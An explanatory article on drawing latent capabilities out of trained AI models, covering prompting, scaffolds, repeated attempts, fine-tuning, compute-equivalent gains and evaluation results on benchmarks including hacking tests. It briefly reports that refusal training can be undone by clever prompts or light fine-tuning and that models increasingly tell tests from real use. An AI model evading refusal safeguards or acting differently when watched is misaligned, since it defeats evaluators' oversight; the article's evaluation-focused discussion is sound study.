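# Extracting latent capabilities from existing AI models, and whether it reduces later surprise

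## What is a latent capability, and what is an overhang?

A latent capability is something a trained AI model could do under better conditions but does not do in ordinary use or testing. Better instructions, extra tools, further training or more computing time can bring out such abilities, and researchers call this work elicitation. They disagree about how much of it developers should do. Some argue for extracting as much as possible from existing models, because undiscovered abilities accumulate and may then appear all at once, when few people are ready for them. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano made a qualified version of this argument in *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities* (2023). Critics answer that drawing more ability out of a model is itself a form of AI progress and brings dangerous systems closer, whatever the motive.

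### How a model is made and used

A large language model is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable settings, called weights. The developer first sets the weights in a long and expensive training run, in which the model learns to predict the next piece of text across an enormous collection of documents and other data. This produces a base model, which is good at continuing a text but much less dependable at answering a question or following an instruction. All later training is called post-training. It includes fine-tuning, in which the model learns from a smaller set of chosen examples, and reinforcement learning, in which the developer scores the model's outputs and adjusts the weights to make high-scoring kinds of output more likely. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, improvements increasingly come from post-training and from letting models use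 more computing power while they produce an answer, though bigger first runs still help.

The finished function is only one part of a chatbot. Harding and Sharadin's *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?* describes it as a map from a list of tokens (words or fragments of words) to a list of scores, one for every token in the model's vocabulary. In symbols, $p_\theta$ takes $(x_1, \dots, x_n)$ to a vector $z \in \mathbb{R}^{|V|}$, where $\theta$ stands for the weights and $V$ for the vocabulary. Other software splits the user's text into tokens before the function runs. A sampling procedure then turns the scores into probabilities, picks a token, adds it to the list and runs the function again.

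A tester can change everything around the function without changing the weights. The prompt is the text that the model receives. A scaffold is a program that gives the model tools, memory and a loop in which to act, so that it can run code, read the error message and try again. Inference compute is the computing power that the model uses while working on a task, usually counted in tokens, and a token budget is the most tokens it may read or write on one attempt. Many models now produce long intermediate reasoning before they answer, and those tokens also count as inference compute.

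### Capability and performance

Performance is what a model does on a particular occasion, and capability is what it could do. Cognitive scientists have drawn much the same distinction for people since the 1960s. In *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, Millière and Rathkopf (2024) illustrate it with a student who doesn't know the material but passes by cheating, and another who knows it but fails because of anxiety. They observe that researchers who study language models almost always use the distinction to discount a model's successes rather than to excuse its failures.

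Some failures should not count as evidence that a model lacks a capability. Language models became notorious for miscounting the letters in "strawberry". The word may reach the model as three tokens, "str", "aw" and "berry", so *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) compares the mistake to a limit of perception, since the model has no direct access to the letters. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes a failure caused by the answer format. A false-belief test checks whether the test-taker can keep track of what another person wrongly believes. A base model may be unable to answer in the required form but still show this ability in the probabilities it assigns to the alternative endings.

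To explain when a model can do something it is not doing, Harding and Sharadin adapt an old idea about human ability, that a person can do a thing if they would succeed on trying. On their account, a model $M$ is able to do $\varphi$ if and only if there is some set of background conditions $B$ (a prompt, a tokenizer, a sampling procedure and so on) under which this conditional holds reliably across the relevant questions: if $M$'s output is best explained as directed at doing $\varphi$, then $M$ succeeds at $\varphi$.

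"Directed at" is used here in place of "trying" and implies nothing about an inner life. Harding and Sharadin propose a behavioural test for it. The output should change when the tester alters something relevant to the task, but not when the tester alters something irrelevant. Suppose a model answers 57 when asked for 23 + 34. If it is adding, replacing 23 with 24 should change the answer, but replacing the plus sign with the word "plus" should not. A model told to reply 57 to everything also gets the sum right, but its answer stays the same when the numbers change, so its success is no evidence that it can add. Memorised answers are weak evidence for the same reason. GPT-4 had largely memorised one well-known set of questions about cause and effect, so a good score on that set is poor evidence of causal reasoning.

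Because a latent capability need only appear under some set of conditions, a failed test is weaker evidence than a passed one. A tester can show that a capability exists by finding one combination of prompt, tools and budget that works, but showing that it doesn't exist would require ruling out every combination, including those nobody has thought of. Barnett and Thiergart (2024) argue in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* that evaluations can set a lower bound on what a system can do but not an upper one, since there is no principled way to tell whether the tester has got the best out of it.

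A passed test is not quite conclusive, because luck or memorisation can produce a pass. A tester can check for luck by repeating the test and for memorisation by writing new questions, but no comparable check can rule out that a prompt nobody thought of would have turned a failure into a pass.

Still, if skilled people have tried many methods at length and failed to elicit an ability, the model is less likely to have it, or it is at least harder for anyone else to elicit. Barnett and Thiergart accept that, for misuse, such a negative result could be enough in principle, because evaluators need only be better than attackers at eliciting abilities, but they doubt that evaluators currently meet that standard. A negative result is only as informative as the effort behind it, so readers need to know what the testers tried. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic tests of AI, argues that a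 claim about a model's capabilities that leaves out how the testers elicited them is really a claim about one testing configuration.

The elicitation gap is the difference between a model's measured performance and the best it could reach with a given amount of further work. For the same reason, that amount of work has to be stated. Researchers may express the gap in points on a test or in time horizon, which is the length of task a model completes at a stated success rate, measured by how long a skilled human needs. They may also express it as a compute-equivalent gain, which is how many times more training compute would have produced the same improvement.

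A model's ability can stay hidden because the model rarely attempts the task, or because it attempts the task and fails. Post-training against harmful requests mostly makes the model attempt them less often, according to Harding and Sharadin. A model trained to refuse to write hate speech produces it far less often, but a clever prompt or a little fine-tuning brings it back, which suggests that the model never lost the ability. Prompting a model to reason step by step instead makes it more likely to succeed when it attempts the task.

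They acknowledge a problem with their account. If a model were trained so thoroughly that no prompt could get it to attempt hate speech, most people would say it had lost the ability, although "if it tried, it would succeed" might still be true. To fix this, they borrow from work on human ability and propose requiring that at least one action the model is likely enough to take would lead to success.

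Whether an ability is latent in a model also depends on what counts as the same model. Harding and Sharadin identify a model with its weights and architecture, so fine-tuning strictly produces a different model, and they would say the same of adding a sufficiently complex scaffold. They allow, however, that if very little further training brings out an ability, this is indirect evidence that the original model had it. *The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) uses a stricter definition, in which an ability is latent if prompting or steering (adjusting the model's internal signals as it runs) can elicit it, and absent if the model needs explicit training to acquire it. However, evaluators who look for dangerous abilities also use fine-tuning, so elicitation in the usual sense includes further training, and some of the abilities it produces may be new.

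### Three kinds of overhang

A capability overhang is unused capability that could be realised quickly once someone tries. Writers use the term for at least three kinds of unused capability.

The oldest use of "overhang" concerns hardware. *Hardware overhang* (AI Impacts, 2018) describes a situation in which enough computers to run many powerful AI systems already exist by the time somebody writes the software. Many such systems could then be running almost as soon as the first one. *We are headed into an extreme compute overhang* (devrandom, 2024) argues that if something like today's language models reached human-level generality, the machines that trained the model could run a million or more copies of it at the same time. People use even this hardware sense differently. *Taboo "compute overhang"* reports that its author's friends gave several different answers when asked what the phrase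 meant, and it advises people to avoid the phrase or define it at every use.

The second stock is ability that nobody has elicited. On CyberSecEval 2, a test of hacking skill, GPT-4 Turbo initially exploited 5% of a set of buffer overflows, which are flaws that let a program write past the memory set aside for it. Barnett and Thiergart recount that when Project Naptime put the same model in a new scaffold, it exploited 71% on a single attempt and 100% with several. Anyone who had planned their defences around the 5% would have badly underestimated the model, with no new release to warn them.

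The third is ability that people know about and can buy but mostly don't use. *Ending the Capability Overhang* (OpenAI, January 2026) uses the term in this sense, to mean the gap between what AI tools can do and how typical users use them. Among subscribers to OpenAI's Plus plan, a power user at the 95th percentile used seven times as many reasoning tokens, which the company called "thinking capabilities", as the median user, and almost three times as many per message. If the power users on both measures are roughly the same people, a good part of the sevenfold gap comes from sending more messages and the rest from sending harder ones. The average OpenAI employee used fifteen times as many as the typical subscriber. Across more than 70 countries, the leading ones used three times as many per person as the lagging ones. Among paying business users active in a given month, 14% had never used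 a reasoning model.

These figures measure how much people use the models, which is only a loose guide to how much ability is wasted. Someone who asks for a recipe needs few reasoning tokens and is not missing much. OpenAI concedes that its measure is an imperfect proxy that does not capture the tools' true ceiling, but it thinks the real gap is larger because the comparison leaves out its most advanced customers. OpenAI also has a commercial interest in greater use. *How countries can end the capability overhang* (Osborne, 2026) used the same numbers to introduce the company's partnerships with governments. The German technology outlet Heise objected, in *OpenAI is concerned about the gap between AI capabilities and applications*, that OpenAI treats heavier use of reasoning as if it were higher productivity and would itself be the main beneficiary of more use.

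One case illustrates how a capability can go unused. In September 2026 an author gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra the text of a forthcoming book and asked for a trailer. Without clear instructions on method, the model opened Blender, a professional 3D modelling program, built an animated scene, wrote a script with jokes, and added voices, music and sound effects, all in 45 minutes. The author, who writes about AI regularly, had not known that the model could operate Blender. He or she used no special scaffold or further training, only a request that few people would have thought to make.

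The three stocks would be used up at different speeds. Idle hardware could be used as soon as the software existed, and a new scaffold can spread in days, but millions of people change their working habits slowly. The discussion below concerns the second stock, unelicited ability, because researchers would reduce it by extracting more from present models.

### Whose surprise

Surprise is the difference between what a specified group expected of AI and what it then observed. The group has to be specified because one group can expect an event that surprises another.

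Developers misjudge models even though they see them first. The International AI Safety Report, as quoted in Computer Weekly's *Second ever international AI safety report published*, says that how models acquire new capabilities is often hard to predict "even for developers". Even when developers judge a model correctly, they can misjudge how people will respond to it. In *AI for self empowerment* (2026), OpenAI recalled being shocked by how quickly the public took up ChatGPT. Christiano worries more about developers misjudging what a model can do. He argues that a company that underestimates its own system will spend too little on precautions, and that debates about how well to guard a model against theft depend on what people think a thief could do with it.

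For evaluators inside or outside a company, the unwelcome surprise is a model that does something after release that it failed to do in testing. The *International AI Safety Report* found that reliable testing before release has become harder, and that models more often distinguish a test from real use. In 2025, several companies released models with extra safeguards because their tests had not shown that the models could meaningfully help novices make biological weapons, but could not rule it out either.

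Governments and the public depend on what others choose to publish, and much of it is out of date or lacking in detail. *Frontier Lag* calls this problem in academic journals the "publication elicitation gap". Slow publication, limited access to models and poor reporting of methods can all lead readers to underestimate what models can do. Christiano expects clear information to matter most for people outside the field, since those who work with the models every day already have a sense of what they can do. He also expects evidence of dangerous abilities to have a major influence on policy.

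These interests can diverge. A company that privately elicits every capability it can reduces its own surprise but not anyone else's, and if it then releases the improved system without warning, it surprises others more. Publishing the results would inform governments and the public. Publishing the methods too would let outsiders check the results, but would also give the methods to rival developers and attackers.

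## How are latent capabilities drawn out of a finished model?

Elicitation ranges from rewording a prompt to a large reinforcement learning run that only well-funded developers can afford. Most of the methods are public. The UK AI Security Institute's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* lists better prompts, tools such as a Python interpreter, choosing the best of many answers, scaffolds, and setups in which several copies of a model criticise each other's work. The institute uses them to estimate what skilled or malicious users could get out of a model.

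Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, count both the compute that a developer spends once on further training and the extra inference compute that every later answer needs. A longer prompt needs no further training but adds compute to each answer, while fine-tuning takes compute up front but often adds none to later answers.

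A school arithmetic problem can show what most of the methods change. *PAL* (Gao, Madaan and colleagues, 2022) describes a bakery that bakes 200 loaves, sells 93 in the morning and 39 in the afternoon, and then gets 6 unsold loaves back from a grocery store. That leaves 200 − 93 − 39 + 6 = 74 loaves. GSM8K is a well-known test of word problems at about this level. *PAL* reports GSM8K scores from 19.7% to 80.4% for Codex, an early OpenAI model, all with the same weights.

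### Prompts

The easiest method is to put a few solved problems before the new one. The examples show the task and the form of the answer, and after several questions with short correct answers, the most likely continuation is another short correct answer. Codex scored 19.7% when the examples gave only questions and final answers. On the bakery problem, a model prompted this way has to produce "74" without first writing out any working.

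Step-by-step prompting gives the model that room. The tester writes out the reasoning in each example, or adds "Let's think step by step" to the prompt. Every token the model writes becomes part of its own input, so it can first work out that 93 + 39 = 132 and then use the 132. Codex's score rose to 65.6%. On the bakery problem, though, the step-by-step answer that Gao and colleagues print is wrong. It adds up the sales correctly but then subtracts the returned loaves instead of adding them, which gives 62.

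These two methods help much less with models that already reason in steps without being told to. Pushkin, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Guidance Starts to Outperform CoT Prompting as LLMs Improve*, tested three small models on GSM8K. Mathstral, which its developer had tuned for mathematics, scored 83.8% with only the problem, 86.1% with "Let's think step by step" added, and at most 74.2% with worked examples from the dataset added instead. The same phrase helped a general-purpose Llama model far more, raising its score from 67.3% to 81.4%. Pushkin and colleagues think the examples distract a capable model because it has to imitate their style and format as well as solve the problem.

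Format alone can make a test score misleading. With one worked example in the prompt, a Qwen model scored 3.0% when a simple rule looked for a number after four hash marks, the dataset's marker for answers. When the testers instead prompted the model to state its final answer, it scored 86.9%. Pushkin and colleagues warn that worked examples are still a standard way to test new models, so some published scores are probably too low.

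### Tools and scaffolds

A tool takes over part of the task that the model does badly. In Gao and colleagues' method, the model writes a short Python program and an interpreter runs it. For the bakery, a correct program stores the four numbers under names such as "loaves returned", subtracts the sales, adds the returns and prints 74. Python cannot correct a misreading of the problem, so if the model had subtracted the returned loaves, the program would also have printed 62. Descriptive names help the model keep track of what each number stands for, and Gao and colleagues found them critical to the method.

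On GSM8K, the programs raised Codex's score from 65.6% to 72.0%. The benefit was much larger when the arithmetic was hard. When Gao and colleagues replaced one number in each problem with a random whole number of up to seven digits, the score for step-by-step reasoning fell to about 23%, while the programs still solved about 61%. They compared the written reasoning for 25 problems with and without the large numbers and found it nearly identical in 16, so the model usually understood the problem and failed at the arithmetic.

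Some tools require a little training before the model can use them. Toolformer, a model with 6.7 billion weights, learned through fine-tuning to call a calculator, a search engine, a calendar, a translator and a question-answering system. It then beat the 175-billion-weight GPT-3 on tests of facts, mathematics and dates. But access to a translator did not significantly improve its translation.

For the bakery problem, a scaffold might run the program, show the model the result, prompt it to check whether 62 makes sense given that some loaves were returned, and let it try again. This is excessive for a one-line sum, but long tasks depend on it because the model has to keep track of what it has already tried.

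Results on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar turn-based games with no instructions, show how much memory can matter. ARC Prize, which runs the test, compares two harnesses (scaffolds) in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. With the standard harness, which lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes, GPT-6 Astra scored at best 62.7%, for about $26,000. The second harness uses purpose-built OpenAI features to preserve the model's hidden reasoning between turns and compress long histories. With it, Astra scored 99.9% for about $19,000. At the lowest reasoning setting above none, switching to the second harness raised its score from 17.5% to 98.0%. Better elicitation also cost less, presumably because the model no longer had to rediscover what it had already worked out.

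*PRO-LONG* (2026) isolates a similar effect. It gives a coding agent a searchable log of everything that has happened in the game, which raises the agent's score on ARC-AGI-3 by 18 points. Further features, such as tools for writing notes, added little. When ARC Prize ran Astra in this harness, the model built more of its own tools. In a maze game with guards, it wrote a program to find routes, then one for combat and one to predict the guards' patrols, and checked its predictions against what happened. A tester who uses a strong model may therefore not need to supply every tool.

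Scaffolds don't always make a difference. *Harness or Model?* (Arjmandi, 2026) compared the harnesses that Anthropic and OpenAI make for their own models with a neutral one on 80 coding tasks. Claude Opus 4.8 solved 48.8% in its own harness and 50.0% in the neutral one, while GPT-5.5 solved 55.6% in its own and 54.4% in the neutral one. Both differences are well within the margin of error. The Claude average combines two opposite results, since Anthropic's harness did 9 points worse on 61 tasks from real code repositories and almost 24 points better on 19 contest problems. The neutral harness also cost 1.3 to 1.6 times as much per solved task with Claude. All of these harnesses were competent, so the result is weak evidence about how a model would do with a poor one.

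### Many attempts

Models usually pick their words partly at random, so a second attempt at a problem may succeed where the first failed. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability $p$, the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds is

$$1-(1-p)^k.$$

With $p = 0.1$ and $k = 40$, this is about 98.5%. In practice it is lower because a model tends to repeat its mistakes. Somebody also still has to pick out the correct answer.

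The simplest way to pick an answer is a majority vote. If 40 attempts at the bakery problem give 74 twenty-five times, 62 ten times and other numbers five times, the system submits 74. Voting removes occasional slips, but it would select the wrong answer if the model usually subtracted the returned loaves. Voting over 40 attempts raised Codex's score with Python programs from 72.0% to 80.4%.

A verifier is a model trained to judge solutions. Davidson and colleagues describe an OpenAI experiment in which a model attempted 7,500 training problems and researchers then fine-tuned it to predict which solutions were correct. At test time, the original model wrote 100 solutions to each new problem and submitted the one the verifier rated highest. A model with 6 billion weights and a verifier did better than one with 175 billion weights that had only learned from correct answers.

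Later researchers trained a verifier on people's judgements of each step, because a flawed argument can reach the right number by luck. Such a verifier could identify the line that subtracted the returned loaves. Collecting the judgements is laborious. The training data contained 800,000 labelled steps, which would take more than 1,000 hours to label at five seconds each.

When software can check the answers, a model can make a very large number of attempts. AlphaCode, a system for programming contests, generated thousands of candidate programs for a problem, discarded those that failed the example tests and submitted ten of the rest. A version with 300 million weights did better with a million candidates per problem than a version with 9 billion weights did with a thousand.

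### Further training

Fine-tuning changes the weights, so the improvement lasts without a longer prompt or repeated attempts. A developer could train a model on thousands of solved word problems until it reliably adds returned goods back to the stock. Data quality matters a great deal. For Minerva, Google fine-tuned its PaLM models on scientific papers, keeping the mathematical symbols that ordinary text cleaning often removes. The 8-billion-weight Minerva beat the original 540-billion-weight PaLM on MATH, a test of harder mathematics problems. The fine-tuning took about 10% as much compute as the original training, which is high for this method.

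Models can also write their own training data. In another experiment in Davidson and colleagues' survey, models invented programming puzzles and proposed solutions, a Python interpreter checked the solutions, and the researchers fine-tuned the models on those that worked. This took about 0.04% of the original training compute and improved the smallest model more than switching to a model trained with 22 times as much compute.

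In reinforcement learning, the model attempts the bakery problem many times, and a program gives a high score to each attempt that ends in 74, so no one has to write out a solution. OpenAI used both reinforcement learning and fine-tuning on written reasoning to produce o1, its first "reasoning model", in 2024. Models trained this way reason at length without a special prompt. Researchers disagree about how much of the improvement comes from latent ability and how much is new.

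Post-training is the most expensive of these methods. *Position* (Goemans, Altman and colleagues, 2026) says it has required more and more resources since late 2024, when reasoning models appeared.

### Compute-equivalent gain

Ten points on a mathematics test and ten points on a general knowledge test are not the same amount of progress. To compare methods that researchers had tested on different benchmarks, Davidson and colleagues converted each improvement into training compute. The compute-equivalent gain is

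$$\text{CEG} = \frac{C'}{C},$$

where $C$ is the compute that went into the model and $C'$ is the compute that a model without the enhancement would need to perform equally well. The calculation has four steps:

1. Measure the performance $p$ of a model trained with compute $C$, without the enhancement.
2. Measure the performance $p^*$ of a model trained with the same compute $C$, with the enhancement.
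3. Estimate the compute $C'$ that would be needed to reach $p^*$ without the enhancement.
4. Divide $C'$ by $C$.

GPT-3 gives a clean example, because OpenAI trained it in several sizes on the same 300 billion tokens. A standard approximation puts training compute at 6 operations per weight per token. The version with 6.7 billion weights therefore took

$$C \approx 6 \times (6.7 \times 10^{9}) \times (3 \times 10^{11}) \approx 1.2 \times 10^{22}$$

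operations, and the version with 175 billion weights took about $3.15 \times 10^{23}$. On SuperGLUE, a set of language tests, the small version with worked examples beat the large one without them. Matching the small version would therefore take more than $3.15 \times 10^{23}$ operations, and the gain is greater than 175/6.7, or about 26. It is a lower bound because nobody trained a model large enough to find the exact point at which the two would be equal.

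If the larger model still scores higher, the third step has to rely on a fitted curve. Verifiers trained on individual steps raised a mathematics score by about 8 points. On the same test, using 200 times as much training compute had raised the score by 20 points, from 52% to 72%. If the score rises linearly with the logarithm of compute, an 8-point gain is equivalent to multiplying training compute by $200^{8/20}$, or about 8.

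The table gives some of Davidson and colleagues' estimates. It shows the one-time compute as a share of the original training compute, and the compute per answer as a multiple of what it was before.

| Method | Example and test | One-time cost | Cost per answer | Compute-equivalent gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worked examples | GPT-3 on SuperGLUE | none | 5 to 50 times | over 26 |
| Step-by-step prompting | PaLM on GSM8K | none | up to 10 times | about 9 |
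| Tools | Toolformer on facts, mathematics and dates | about 0.1% | unchanged | over 20 |
| Scaffold | GPT-3.5 in a tree-search scaffold, on programming | none | about 80 times | over 10 |
| Selection | Verifier choosing from 100 solutions, on GSM8K | about 0.05% | about 200 times | over 26 |
| Fine-tuning | Minerva on MATH | about 10% | unchanged | over 67 |

Most enhancements in the survey improved performance more than a fivefold increase in training compute would have, and some more than a twentyfold increase. Fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training. In 2023 this was good evidence that a model's abilities at the end of its first training run were a poor guide to what people would soon do with it. But the figures describe models that are now several generations old, and the survey had weaknesses even then.

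Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments. They took their numbers from papers introducing new methods, and researchers have reason to choose tests that suit their own method. Many of the gains are also narrow. A calculator helps a model only with arithmetic, while a larger training run improves it at almost everything, so a method that matches 20 times the training compute on one benchmark improves the model much less overall than 20 times the compute would.

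A gain can also look large because extra training compute barely improved the baseline. The largest PaLM model had seen too little data for its size, which inflated the estimated gain from step-by-step prompting. When Davidson and colleagues repeated the estimate with data from newer models, most of the gains were between 1.2 and 2. For Minerva, a more extreme case, a fitted curve gave a gain of 1,700 on MATH, and 1.2 million with majority voting. Davidson and colleagues say some of these estimates seem implausibly high.

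They also didn't know what happens when someone combines several methods, but they suspected that the total gain falls well short of the product of the separate gains. The Codex results are consistent with this, though they are measured in percentage points rather than multiples. Starting from step-by-step prompting at 65.6%, the Python tool alone added 6.4 points and voting alone added 12.4. Together they added 14.8 points, less than the sum of 18.8, so the two evidently fixed some of the same errors.

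In August 2025, Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* later applied the measure to reasoning models, comparing o1 with GPT-4o, its likely predecessor, and making similar comparisons for other models. It put the gain at roughly 10, for what was probably less than 20% more training compute. About half of the gain seemed to come from the training and half from the model's longer reasoning on each question. This split depends on a guess that Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet was Claude 3.5 Sonnet with reasoning training added. Individual estimates ranged from 1 to 100, and about a tenth of the benchmarks Epoch AI checked showed essentially no improvement.

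### Gains that need no new model

Goemans and colleagues, most of whom work at Google DeepMind, group improvements by what someone needs to obtain them. They use "non-model gains" to mean improvements that come from neither the first training run nor standard post-training, and divide these into inference gain, systems gain and asset gain.

Inference gain comes from using more compute on each task. Qwen3-4B, a small model whose weights anyone can download, performed about as well as OpenAI's much stronger o3-mini with a technique that repeatedly merges several candidate solutions into better ones. Anyone who can pay for the extra computing time can get this kind of gain, and developers cannot put reliable safeguards on a model that people run on their own machines.

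Systems gain comes from tools, scaffolds, elaborate prompts and fine-tuning for a narrow purpose. Goemans and colleagues' main example is Big Sleep, Google's successor to Project Naptime. It connected a language model to a code browser and a debugger, and became the first such agent to discover a zero-day, a security flaw unknown to the software's makers. Building a scaffold like this takes skill, but once the method is known, others can copy it for free. Goemans and colleagues expect simple tools to add less as models improve, and complex systems to sometimes add more. Arjmandi found that ordinary coding harnesses nearly tied, which fits the prediction about simple tools. Astra's 37-point jump shows that the choice of scaffold can still matter a great deal for a very strong model.

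Asset gain comes from combining a model with something its developer lacks. A government might connect one to classified data on software flaws, or let it practise on a secret cyber range, a simulated network for attack exercises. These examples are hypothetical, and Goemans and colleagues say that the size of such gains is very hard to estimate. As evidence that the gains could be large, they cite a 2023 survey by Davidson and colleagues for the claim that specialised datasets can help as much as a thousandfold increase in compute. This evidence is weak because the survey's gains of that size come from Minerva's doubtful curve, from Minerva combined with voting, and from a test of instruction-following that measured exactly what the developer had trained the model to do.

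The strength of the underlying model still matters. Goemans and colleagues acknowledge that a scaffold can improve a weak model only to a limited extent, and Big Sleep used a model at or near the frontier. Even so, a developer can buy plenty of inference compute for its tests, but it can't test with scaffolds that haven't been built yet or methods that other organisations keep secret.

### An outside team beats the developer's score

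In November 2025, a small company called Poetiq got a higher score with a Google model than Google had on ARC-AGI-2, an earlier ARC Prize benchmark of visual puzzles. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. Google's best published result was 45%, from Gemini 3 Deep Think, a version that reasons for much longer than the ordinary model. According to TechTalks' *Beyond raw intelligence* (2025), Poetiq scored 54% at $30.57 a problem, against $77.16 for Deep Think.

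Poetiq used the ordinary Gemini 3 Pro without retraining it. Tom's Guide's *This tiny AI startup just crushed Google’s Gemini 3* describes a loop in which the system generates, criticises, refines and verifies a solution. ARC Prize (2025) checked the result and measured the same model without the loop at 31%, for $0.81 a task. The loop therefore added 23 points and multiplied the cost by almost 40, though it was still cheap compared with Deep Think.

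ARC-AGI puzzles suit this method unusually well. Every puzzle comes with solved examples, so a loop can test a proposed rule on them and revise it until it fits before submitting an answer. Most real tasks lack such a check. ARC Prize observed that the refinement scaffolds it had seen were domain-specific and still depended on the underlying model's knowledge of the subject. It also found signs that Gemini's training data included similar puzzles. The model's reasoning used the benchmark's usual colours, although the prompt contained only numbers and never mentioned ARC.

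Other outside teams soon did the same with other models. The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization* (2025) reported that in December Poetiq reached 75% with OpenAI's GPT-5.2 for under $8 a task, though on the public puzzles rather than the hidden ones. The AI company Imbue (2026) used a scaffold that evolves better solutions over many rounds. In Imbue's own tests, the scaffold raised Gemini 3 Flash from 34.0% to 61.4% at $2.42 a task, and the open-weight model Kimi K2.5 from 12.1% to 34.0% at $2.67.

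The gap was even wider on the first day of ARC-AGI-3, in March 2026. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.25% with plain step-by-step reasoning, at a cost of $8,900. Symbolica's *From 0% to 36% on Day 1 of ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that the same model scored 36% in the company's own scaffold, for $1,005. Nobody had verified the 36% score, and Symbolica used only the public games, so the two scores are not strictly comparable. By July, however, *PRO-LONG* had raised Opus 4.6's score to 42.4%.

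At the end of 2025, ARC Prize expected developers to build general versions of these improvements into their own products. OpenAI itself provided the context features that raised GPT-6 Astra's score to 99.9% in September 2026.

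## How much does a measured score depend on the effort spent?

Many of the gains described so far come from people who were promoting a method or trying to win a contest, using tests that suited them. Applying the same extra effort to many models and tests is a fairer way to measure how much effort matters. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) did this at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*. They kept their methods simple enough for any evaluator to copy, so a more determined tester could probably get higher scores from the same models.

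### The same extra effort on seven benchmarks

The main experiment tested three successive models from Anthropic (Claude Opus 4, 4.5 and 4.6) and three from OpenAI (GPT-5, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4), released between May 2025 and March 2026, on five benchmarks. In TerminalBench, models complete tasks on a computer's command line, and in SWE-Bench Pro they make changes to real software projects. FrontierMath contains expert-level mathematics problems, and Humanity's Last Exam contains specialist questions from many academic fields. HealthBench consists of conversations about health, with marking schemes that doctors designed.

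McFadyen and colleagues added results that AISI had already collected on two hacking tests. Ten models had attempted 71 "capture the flag" tasks, in which a model must find a weakness in a small system and use it to retrieve a hidden code. Five had attacked The Last Ones, a simulated company network that takes 32 steps to compromise fully. The study covers 12 models in all, some of which appear in more than one group.

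Every model in the main experiment worked in the same plain scaffold, with three changes to the usual conditions. First, the token budget rose to between 5 and 30 million tokens per attempt, although the hacking tests allowed 50 and 100 million. Second, the scaffold used context compaction, which replaced earlier text with the model's own summary once the text in front of the model passed 130,000 tokens. This let the model keep working beyond the length it can read at once. Third, a model could submit up to 999 answers to one task, although a second model ended the attempt after three consecutive submissions that meant the same thing.

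Each model attempted each task five times under each of two conditions. Without feedback, it received only confirmation that its answer had been saved. With "oracle" feedback, it received a verdict of correct or incorrect, or a partial score on HealthBench, and the attempt ended once an answer was fully correct. The best submission counted under both conditions.

The table compares the larger budgets with those that published evaluations usually allow. Where the usual budget varies, the table uses the top of the range. The gains are averages over the six models. They are in percentage points, except for HealthBench, which has its own scale.

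| Benchmark | Tasks | Usual budget (tokens) | Larger budget (tokens) | Gain without feedback | Gain with feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TerminalBench | 86 | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 1.2 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 100 | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| FrontierMath | 12 | 1 million | 10 million | 11.4 | 11.9 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 100 | 64,000 | 5 million | 8.3 | 15.5 |
| HealthBench | 100 | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.1 | 0.5 |

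The gains are hard to compare because the budgets grew by very different factors. TerminalBench scores rose only slightly, but the budget rose by only about a third, and all six models were still improving when the tokens ran out. At the same rate, a tenfold increase would add about 9 points, which is close to the FrontierMath gain. By contrast, SWE-Bench Pro scores seem close to their limit under this method, since nearly doubling the budget added 0.3 points. The FrontierMath figure is imprecise because the study used only 12 problems, and its margin of error, 11 points, is almost as large as the gain.

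HealthBench is the clearest case where more compute stopped helping. The larger budget was 625 times the usual one, but all six models' scores levelled off before reaching even the usual budget. AISI's later explanation is that extra compute helps most where a model can check its own work, for example by running a program to see whether it fails. A model can't try out medical advice on a patient. McFadyen and colleagues also say that the models may have lacked the knowledge, the scaffold may not have suited the task, or the grading model may have been unable to recognise further improvement.

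Scores on both hacking tests rose substantially when models used more tokens. All ten models were still improving on the capture-the-flag tasks at 50 million tokens. On The Last Ones, three of the five models were still improving at 100 million. Of the other two, Claude Sonnet 4.5, the oldest of the five, had stalled early in the attack, and Claude Mythos Preview, the newest, had levelled off near the end of it.

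Scoring the best of several answers instead of the first raised the success rate on every benchmark, by 6 points on FrontierMath, 10 on TerminalBench, 14 on SWE-Bench Pro and HealthBench, and 17 on Humanity's Last Exam. (For HealthBench, success means beating the median score.) On most of the benchmarks, two or three further answers produced nearly all of the gain, but on Humanity's Last Exam the models kept finding correct answers until about the twelfth or thirteenth.

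A tester can also divide a token budget among several independent attempts. When ten attempts shared the budget, the chance that at least one succeeded rose from 42% to 61% on Humanity's Last Exam, but only from 62.5% to 65.3% on FrontierMath, where each attempt needs many tokens. GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6 did worse on FrontierMath with ten short attempts than with one long one. The best way to divide a budget therefore depends on both the task and the model.

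Newer models gained more from large budgets, so testing with a small fixed budget underestimates them more than it does older models. McFadyen and colleagues checked whether the newer models gained more because they solved new tasks, solved the same tasks more consistently or used fewer tokens. Newer models solved more tasks on all six benchmarks in this analysis and were more consistent on five, but used significantly fewer tokens on only four.

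Even with the large budgets, more than nine in ten unsolved attempts on FrontierMath, HealthBench and SWE-Bench Pro ended with tokens left over because the model kept repeating an answer. A scaffold that pushed the model to try a new approach might have made better use of those tokens.

### How many months is the gap worth?

AISI's *More compute, more capability*, a post from July 2026, shows that models need more tokens for tasks that would take a skilled human longer. For each of 211 software tasks and 78 hacking tasks, AISI found the successful attempt by any model that used the fewest tokens. It fitted a power law with an exponent of about 0.7 to 1.0, which means that doubling the human time would multiply the tokens needed by 1.6 to 2. The post also gives round figures of thousands of tokens for a task that takes a human a minute, millions for an hour and billions for a week. These imply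 a much steeper rise, so the exact relationship is uncertain.

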